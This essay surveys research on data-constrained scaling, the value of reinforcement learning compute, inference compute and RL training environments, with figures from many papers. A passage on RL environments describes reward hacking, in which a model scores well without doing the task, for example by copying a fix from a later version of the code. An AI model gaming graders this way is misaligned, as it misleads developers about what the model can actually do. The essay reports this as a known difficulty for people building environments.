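Overfitting happens when a model memorises its training text at the expense of patterns that also hold in new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put it into the scaling law directly. They count every repeated token as fresh in the Chinchilla formula and then add a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is

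P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes. Even this one-constant penalty fitted the results much better than the 2023 law, and a more detailed version showed that each further repeat does more damage than the last.

For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two laws lead to different choices. The best choice under the 2023 law is a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which reached a loss of 2.96. The best choice under the new law is a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which reached 2.88. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants that Muennighoff's team had fitted to another group's experiments. Those constants explained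 only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs, which involve no repetition, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. For each model size, they trained models for a single pass on different amounts of fresh text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as a run with repeats. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300 tokens per parameter.

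Their results imply a much lower ceiling than the 2023 law does. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a model with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. At that point the text was worth a little over three times its size, whereas Muennighoff's formula gives 4.75 times. Within the range of models and passes they tested, any further compute raised the predicted loss, however it was split between model size and passes. Larger models also reached their limit in fewer passes. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than four for one with 2 billion.

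*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* points to an even tighter limit for large models. It keeps the form of the 2023 law but lets R* vary with model size and the amount of unique text per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, its fitted constants give an R* of about 19 for a 14-million-parameter model and about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model. Extrapolating to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters gives an R* below 1, which would mean that no number of repeats could double the value of the text. However, Chinchilla is more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the experiments.

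These two papers disagree about whether repeated text is worth more or less when there is more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong find that it is worth more, and they think the other paper found the opposite because it worked backwards from a fitted curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss can greatly change the implied amount of text. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements look more reliable on this point, but they trained without any of the usual protections against overfitting, and their largest model had 2 billion parameters. How much repetition is worth in a frontier run is still an open question.

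### Methods that need less text

Overfitting depends on how the developer trains the model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the loss rise again, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, fixed this. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one.

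With that change, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. For an infinitely large model, the estimated factor was 2.29. These gains are in addition to those from repeating the text, because the standard recipe already used the number of passes that worked best for it.

The next step was to train several models separately and average their predictions, a technique called ensembling. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the standard recipe achieves with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

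By the usual approximation, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight passes over 200 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1,100 times as much as a single pass with a model sized to suit that much text. Kim and colleagues found that models in an ensemble should make about twice as many passes as a model trained alone, so an ensemble of five takes about ten times the compute of that single model. The tenfold increase raised the saving from 2.09 to 3.75, which is equivalent to having 1.8 times as much text.

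Distilling an ensemble into a single smaller model can reduce the compute needed for inference, though not for training. An ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss of 3.32. A single 300-million-parameter student distilled from it reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained normally.

The savings were similar from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and Kim's team expect them to persist with more text. The team also trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a single model trained with the original settings on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. At 4 billion tokens, about half of the improvement over the original settings came from smaller training batches and repeated passes over the text, and the rest came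 from ensembling.

Another line of work changes what the model learns to predict. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Diffusion language models instead learn to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that when both kinds are trained on repeated text, diffusion models outperform autoregressive ones once training compute passes a threshold.

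*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) puts the saving at more than a factor of three. Every model in that comparison trained on 96 billion tokens in total, drawn from between 0.5 and 96 billion unique tokens, so models with the smallest collection went through it 192 times. The diffusion models overtook the others later in training when there was more unique text, and with more than about 1.5 billion unique tokens they had not overtaken them by the end.

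Much of this advantage seems to have come from comparing diffusion models with weak autoregressive models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to hiding tokens, which keeps the model from memorising its text. Autoregressive models did as well or better when trained with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

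Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, this large gap disappeared, and the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the autoregressive model. The figure for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so we can't tell from the last two figures which model was better.

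Hiding tokens still helped a little when added to strong weight decay. Xu's team trained autoregressive models to predict the next token from both the original text and a copy with random gaps. With 200 to 400 million unique tokens, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. It also roughly doubled the compute, because each batch had to go through the network a second time.

### Why no single conversion rate exists

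A more data-efficient method reduces the minimum amount of unique text needed to reach a given loss. If it makes each unique token worth m tokens, the data penalty becomes B/(mU)^β. In the example with a trillion tokens, a method that makes each token worth five would lower the minimum needed to match the original loss from 136 billion tokens to 27 billion. A developer with 150 billion tokens could then match that loss with a model of 68 billion parameters, instead of the 100 trillion needed under the old method. The amount of compute that replaces a given amount of text therefore changes whenever methods improve, so forecasters can't treat today's rate as constant.

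If the forecaster put the improvement from strong weight decay into the software factor instead, that factor would have to be below 1 in some runs and infinite in others. In the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay gave a higher loss than the standard setting at every compute budget when all the text was fresh, so its compute-equivalent gain was below 1.

With only 250 million unique tokens, strong weight decay began to give a lower loss than standard weight decay at around 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP reduced the loss with strong weight decay from 3.08 to 3.01. With standard weight decay the loss went from 3.13 to 3.14, even though the researchers had used their law to choose the model size and number of passes. If the loss with standard weight decay has levelled off there, no amount of extra compute would bring it down to 3.01, so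 the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

How well extra compute replaces unique text also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on seven sources. After 16 passes, the model trained on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte worse than at its best point, while the model trained on books had not got worse. Extra passes are therefore a better substitute for new prose than for new code. If the same holds for skills that depend on those kinds of text, weak separability fails here too.

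Models trained with the same amount of compute on the same text can reach different losses, depending on the order of the repeats. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text several times in a row before moving to the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repeats over separate passes.

### How long public text will last

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when training will use up public text. The 2024 version estimates that, if trends continue, developers will train models on roughly the entire stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if they train smaller models on more text than the balanced split calls for. An earlier version, which Muennighoff and colleagues cite, forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024.

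Newer figures allow a rough check. In their extrapolation for filtering, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 41 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues cite fourfold annual growth in pretraining compute but only 3% in web text. Under the balanced split, the amount of text needed would double each year. In about two and a half years, around 2029, the largest runs would need more text than the 240-trillion-token web collection in Mohri and colleagues' extrapolation.

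But a filter that keeps 13% of that collection, as RefinedWeb did in Mohri's experiments, would leave about 31 trillion tokens. Today's largest training runs would have to repeat some of that text. The 2026–2032 range therefore still looks reasonable, and the date depends mainly on how much low-quality text developers are willing to use. The calculation leaves out private text and any public text missing from the web collection.

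If demand for training text doubles every year, a method that makes the existing text worth twice as much delays the shortage by only one year. Training on the whole stock four times would delay it by about two years, by Muennighoff's formula. The 5.17-fold data saving that Kim's team estimated would delay it by about 2.4 years, if the saving held at frontier scale and developers could afford the extra compute.

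Muennighoff's team found that adding Python code to the training text could double the effective amount of data, even for tests of ordinary language. Demand for text will grow more slowly if developers put more of their new compute into reinforcement learning.

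## Whether reinforcement learning can be counted in pretraining compute

A developer can count the operations used in pretraining and in reinforcement learning (RL) and add them together. But the total predicts capability only if each RL operation adds as much capability as a fixed number of pretraining operations. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this number varies with how much RL the developer has already done, which model the RL starts from, and the task.

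### Learning from checked answers

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learned partly from problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this kind of training in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. A typical round has four steps:

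1. The current model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems, reasoning at length before each answer.
2. A program scores every answer, for example with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The program subtracts from each score the average score of the 16 attempts at the same problem.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and the tokens in below-average answers become less likely.

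If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, although writing the answers took just as much compute. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of the update. They also dropped a problem for good once the model got it right at least 90% of the time.

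### How much one attempt can teach

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient way to learn. He compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A model that has already learned a lot can partly guess the next token from the context, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

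In RL, the model writes a chain of reasoning and then gets a single verdict, right or wrong. The verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries 0.08 bits on average, because failure is the expected result. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Ord guesses that longer software tasks take about a million. Pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as RL at 10,000 tokens per attempt, and about 3 million times as much at a million tokens per attempt.

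The real gap is probably smaller, because most of those 3 bits are detail that nobody could predict. The corrected Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's loss at about 2.8 bits per token and a perfect predictor's at 2.6. That leaves about 0.2 bits per token for the model to learn, which reduces pretraining's advantage over 10,000-token attempts to a factor of about 2,000. Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit could carry more than one bit. He also accepts that knowing whether a solution worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

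If RL's disadvantage were constant, a forecaster could still count RL in pretraining compute by dividing the RL compute by 2,000. A reader of Ord's later essay, *How well does RL scale* (2025), similarly commented that a constant penalty moves the curve of performance against log(compute) sideways but doesn't change its slope. But the penalty probably isn't constant, because developers are training models on longer and longer tasks, which take more tokens per verdict.

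### Reasoning models measured in pretraining compute

The early results of RL look far better than the information argument would lead one to expect. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg calculated compute-equivalent gains for reasoning models, much as Davidson and colleagues had for earlier post-training techniques. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to estimate how much pretraining compute would have been needed to match o1's score. They then compared this estimate with the compute used for GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's base model.

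On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9. The joint essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers reports scores of 48% for GPT-4o and 77% for o1 at its highest reasoning setting. It estimates that o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. If so, each operation of reasoning training was equivalent to at least 80 pretraining operations on this benchmark.

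An RL operation could be worth 80 times as much as a pretraining operation, despite offering a tiny fraction of the information, partly because RL was teaching the model to make better use of what it had learned in pretraining. RL was also still at an early stage, when a small absolute amount of compute can bring large gains. And o1 generated longer chains of thought before answering, so some of its improvement came from inference compute.

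Ho and Berg tried to separate the effects of longer thinking and better training using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a factor of 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3. This split is rough because Claude 3.7 may have had other improvements besides reasoning training, and even without extended thinking it wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

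The gains also varied by task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7's gain was four times higher on mock AIME problems than on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg compared pairs of models on a wider range of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of them. They found little sign of improvement on GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Scores on most other benchmarks rose by more than 5 percentage points, but benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and this kind of training works best on tasks with such answers.

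For large gains, the equivalent pretraining run may not be possible, because it could need more text than exists. The conversion then describes a hypothetical model on an extrapolated curve. The published yearly rates of software progress don't help much, because none of them fully captures post-training, as Ho notes in his newsletter essay for Epoch AI.

### Compute spent when the model is used

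OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart in which its AIME score rises from about 20% to 80% as inference compute increases 100-fold. Training compute stays the same throughout. A formula for capability therefore needs inference compute, I, as a separate input alongside effective training compute, E:

score on task i = fᵢ(E, I)

The exact claim allows for this by comparing systems with the same inference compute. But RL also changes how much a model gains from thinking for longer. Ord describes one case in which RL modestly improved results at a fixed reasoning length. The trained model could also make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, which improved its results much more. The compute-equivalent gain from RL is therefore small if the models being compared must answer briefly and large if they can think at length.

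Ord used the same announcement to compare the returns to RL and inference. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. This is consistent with a later OpenAI chart, in which the score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold.

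He then cited others' estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. Together, these figures imply that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. An increase in RL compute would therefore be equivalent to its cube root in pretraining compute, so a 1,000-fold increase in RL would match a 10-fold increase in pretraining.

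Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls this evidence thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and Ord was reading slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe has more than twice the slope of an older standard method, though at a much smaller scale than o1. If the slope also doubled at OpenAI's scale, then by Ord's reasoning 1,000 times as much RL would be worth 100 times as much pretraining, instead of 10 times. The conversion rate would therefore depend on the RL method.

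Inference compute can't always substitute for RL. Epoch AI points out that RL lets a model do some tasks it couldn't do before with any inference budget. Ord replies to a similar objection that RL makes such tasks possible mostly by enabling longer reasoning, so users still have to pay for the extra tokens.

Models also need fewer tokens for a given result as they improve. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini took about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that in December GPT-5.2 took about 5 million. o3 also does significantly better when it has access to tools, with no additional training.

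### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that results during RL follow an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, and C is the RL compute. R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the success rates over the next 50,000.

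As with loss curves, a method that improves only C_mid has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If the method also changes B, that factor varies with scale. If it raises the ceiling, it eventually reaches performance that the old method can't match with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

One of the team's changes shows how this could happen. RL typically uses separate programs to generate answers and to train on them, and small rounding differences make the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Suppose the versions with and without the fix both start at 20%, have B = 1, and reach half their gain after one unit of compute. These three assumptions are invented, but the ceilings are measured.

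| Compute with the fix | Success rate | Compute needed without the fix | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 47.3% | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 50.8% | 24.6 | 8.2 |
| 3.5 | 51.9% | 287 | 82 |
| 4 | 52.8% | no amount is enough | no finite value |

A method can also start behind and end up ahead. When the team let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, or used larger training batches, performance improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. Such a change has a compute-equivalent gain below 1 in a short run. In a long enough run the gain is no longer finite, because no amount of compute would bring the original method to the same performance.

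However, the ceiling doesn't depend on any one part of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time. Most of these versions, including the one without the precision fix, reached nearly the same ceiling as the full recipe and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it. But in a larger mixture-of-experts model, removing the fix made the results worse. Three identical runs of the full recipe gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of one another, so small differences between methods may be noise.

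Short runs can't establish whether the curve is about to level off or where its ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against log(compute) to two RL runs, and the fits were often almost indistinguishable. When the team nearly doubled the compute, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off. A straight line has no ceiling, so whether a forecaster gets a finite multiplier can depend on which curve they fit.

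### What RL needs from the base model

Khatri's curve applies to one base model and one set of problems. When the team moved from a model with 8 billion parameters to a much larger mixture-of-experts model, the performance ceiling rose considerably. The larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the RL compute. More pretraining can therefore lead to performance that the smaller model might never reach with more RL.

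A base model also has to get some answers right before RL can improve it. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance per attempt is 0.1%, the 15% falls to 1.6%. Forethought gives this as one reason to think that RL works very badly, or not at all, below a certain scale.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the two stages interact by using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then used RL on puzzles with one best move at each step. In 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt followed the formula

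R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL the RL compute. The function f gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the scores of models pretrained on more tokens also rose faster during RL. The team found a similar pattern in mathematics, using 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

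In this formula, RL compute can't be converted to pretraining compute at a fixed rate. Each further operation of RL raises the score by less than the one before, and the size of the gain depends on how much text the model has already been trained on. A forecaster could still calculate the score from the formula, but not from the total of RL and pretraining compute.

If developers always chose the best split of compute between pretraining and RL, total compute could again predict the score, as it does when they choose Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text. This would work only for a single measure of performance, because the best split depends on the measure, even for one set of chess puzzles. When the 20-million-parameter chess model was measured on solving puzzles at the first attempt, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When the larger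 models had 16 attempts at each puzzle and only one had to succeed, RL hardly helped and sometimes did slight harm, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

### How developers have split their compute

Public figures for large language models are scarce and don't always agree. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, based on 100,000 GPU-hours. The joint essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers puts it at about a fifth. Counting GPU-hours instead of operations is unlikely to explain the difference. Generating answers usually uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so counting operations should make the RL share smaller.

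RL's share of training compute has grown quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri and colleagues. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart that Ord reads as showing about equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute. The joint essay estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less total training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

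RL's early gains are therefore a poor guide to how much compute later gains will need. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. A forecaster who includes the gains of 2024 and 2025 in a constant software factor assumes that developers can keep getting such gains with almost no extra compute. The totals may also leave out some of the compute behind RL, such as that used to train reward models, which score answers that a simple program can't check.

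### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use those it already has. Cheng and colleagues report that Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with RL solved more problems than the original model when both had only a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had many. This suggests that RL mostly makes good answers easier to find. If so, a user who can check answers could get much of the benefit by using more inference compute with the original model.

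Later work found exceptions. ProRL (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and reported solutions the original model had not found. Cheng and colleagues saw both patterns. After RL on mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B usually did better with one attempt at a mathematics problem but worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task the original model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

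The team also compared the strategies the two versions of Qwen used on 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Shen's team found something similar in chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the model more likely to choose correct moves that it already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened the model's preference for wrong moves.

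None of this proves that RL created an ability from nothing, since 16 attempts can easily miss a rare strategy. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can increase the number of problems a model solves just by changing how often it uses each strategy. For example, a strategy that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, but is almost certain to appear if RL raises its frequency to one in 100. This would look like a new ability to someone who ran 1,024 attempts, but not to someone who ran a million. How much pretraining the RL was worth therefore also depends on the inference budget.

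### The same training, opposite results

The clearest evidence against a single conversion rate is how training affects tasks it did not include. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for the same number of steps. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve its performance on every other task.

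When an RL run improves a model's mathematics but makes another skill worse, its compute-equivalent gain is above 1 for mathematics and below 1 for the other skill, so no single factor for RL can describe both. A forecaster couldn't use a fixed factor for each task either, because the same training affected the two base models differently.

Ord expects RL to produce deep but narrow improvements, with the narrowness becoming more obvious as RL takes a larger share of training. His example is DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, one of which was far better than any human at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because language models start with much broader knowledge and reasoning training has raised scores on most of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. Khatri and colleagues also found steady, predictable improvement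 in both mathematics and code when they trained one model on both. Developers can therefore broaden the gains from RL by training on more kinds of task, provided they have suitable problems and a reliable way to score the answers.

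## Tasks that need their own data and practice environments

Practice problems with reliable scoring are expensive to make, and few exist for many kinds of work. If a model can learn some skills only by practising them, two developers with the same effective compute could produce systems with different abilities because one had better practice material.

### What an RL environment contains

An RL environment gives the model something to act on, such as a folder of code or a simulated company, and a set of actions it can take. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment startups for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of fixing a bug. The environment contains a project's code from a time when some of its tests failed. The model can read files, edit them and run programs. When it finishes,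 the grader runs the tests to check whether they pass.

Office work needs a more elaborate simulation. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop for computer parts, where the model works in customer support. The model has 23 tools for searching and changing more than 2,500 linked records, including orders, warranty terms and company policies. One task is to find every order for a certain product in November. The search tool returns at most ten results at a time and gives no warning when there are more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received ten orders, the oldest from 18 November, and reported them as the full list. Experts write a checklist for each task, a language model checks the answer against it, and the reward is the share of items the answer satisfies.

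Realistic tools are hard to build. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people often use AI to throw together website copies that are too buggy to be useful. Scoring is even harder. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In the bug example, the model might look up a later version of the code and copy the fix. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. Even when a model does the task, its score can mislead, because a clumsy repair may pass the same tests as a well-designed one.

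The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Long tasks cost more because each attempt uses more compute.

### Why practice might be the limit

More compute can't make up for missing practice on a task if three things are true:

1. The task is rare in text, so more pretraining teaches the model little about it.
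2. Skill transfers only partly from other tasks, so practice on plentiful problems such as mathematics is not enough.
3. Success is hard to check, so the developer can't simply spend compute on more scored attempts.

If any of these is false, developers can use compute to get around the shortage. Training repeatedly on the few tasks that exist helps only until the model solves them every time.

### Tasks that are rare in text

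People often publish the results of their work but seldom record every click and search that led to them. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that examples of using software tools over many steps are scarce in internet text.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six domains, first separately and then together. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved even when the training problems came from another domain. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables improved much less unless the training included problems of the same kind. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern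 in a 4-billion-parameter model, with mathematics improving after training on any domain and puzzles improving mainly after training on puzzles.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining had already taught the models a lot about the first three domains, and that RL brought this knowledge out. Difficulty could also be part of the explanation, because training on other domains raised scores less on the harder mathematics and coding tests than on the easier ones.

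On zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 45.2%. Another team's model, trained from the same base but with a focus on mathematics, scored 0.5% on the puzzles and 47.5% on competition mathematics, where the first model scored 34.9%. Part of the gap on the puzzles may come from learning how to format the answer. But no single ranking of the two models fits both results, and more practice at mathematics had not produced much skill at the puzzles.

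### How far skill transfers

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in five environments, then tested every copy in all five. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

| Trained on | Web shopping | Search questions | Crafting game | Household tasks | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
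| Search questions | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Crafting game | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Household tasks | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| Grid world | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The model gained 15 to 65 points in the environment it trained in, but only 3.4 points on average in the others. Practice with a search engine taught it to write better queries, which also helped it in the shopping environment. The grid world lists the allowed actions at every step, and the model trained there came to depend on that list, so it did badly in the shopping environment, which doesn't provide one.

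Models seem to struggle more with unfamiliar environments than with harder tasks. When Xi and colleagues trained a model only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose by 60 points.

Studies disagree about how far skill at reasoning problems transfers between subjects. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that models trained on code improved by 15.4% in mathematics, more than the 9.5% they gained in code. But training on mathematics or code did not, on average, improve performance on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics improved only marginally in code and science, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

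*REASONING GYM* (2025) found stronger transfer between domains. Training models on algorithmic tasks improved their performance in algebra by 29.1% and in geometry by 22.3%, although they had not been trained on problems from either. Algorithmic tasks, algebra and geometry all use step-by-step procedures, which could explain why transfer was much better than from mathematics to factual knowledge.

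Training in a wider range of environments seems to help models handle unfamiliar ones. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) made models more robust in new domains just by adding irrelevant details to their training inputs.

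A developer can add tasks to an existing environment or build new environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that general agents need new environments, because adding a task changes the goal but not how the environment responds to an action.

Szot and colleagues tested a similar choice with 849 models trained on subsets of 458,752 tasks. An AI model wrote the tasks and the 64 simulated apps they used. As the number of tasks grew, adding new tools and new starting data became more valuable than writing more tasks for the same tools. A formula that included the mix of tasks, tools and starting data predicted the scores of the largest runs with an average error of 0.029 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.171 for a formula based on the number of tasks alone.

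In this experiment, the number of tasks roughly determines training compute for a model of a given size. The large difference in error therefore suggests that forecasters need to know what the compute was used for, as well as how much was used. The models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, so the result may not carry over exactly to RL.

### When success is hard to check

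*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) argues that progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers, and that finance, law and manufacturing still lack such tests. The history fits this claim, but cause and effect are hard to separate because researchers may build tests mainly for fields where they already expect progress.

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. We would expect this gap if training had concentrated on work that programs can score, but it could also mean only that automatic tests miss many faults.

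Differences between occupations give the premise less support. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. Legal work had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, as the premise would predict. But installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69.0%, even though it is not among the main areas Barber and Denain list for RL environments.

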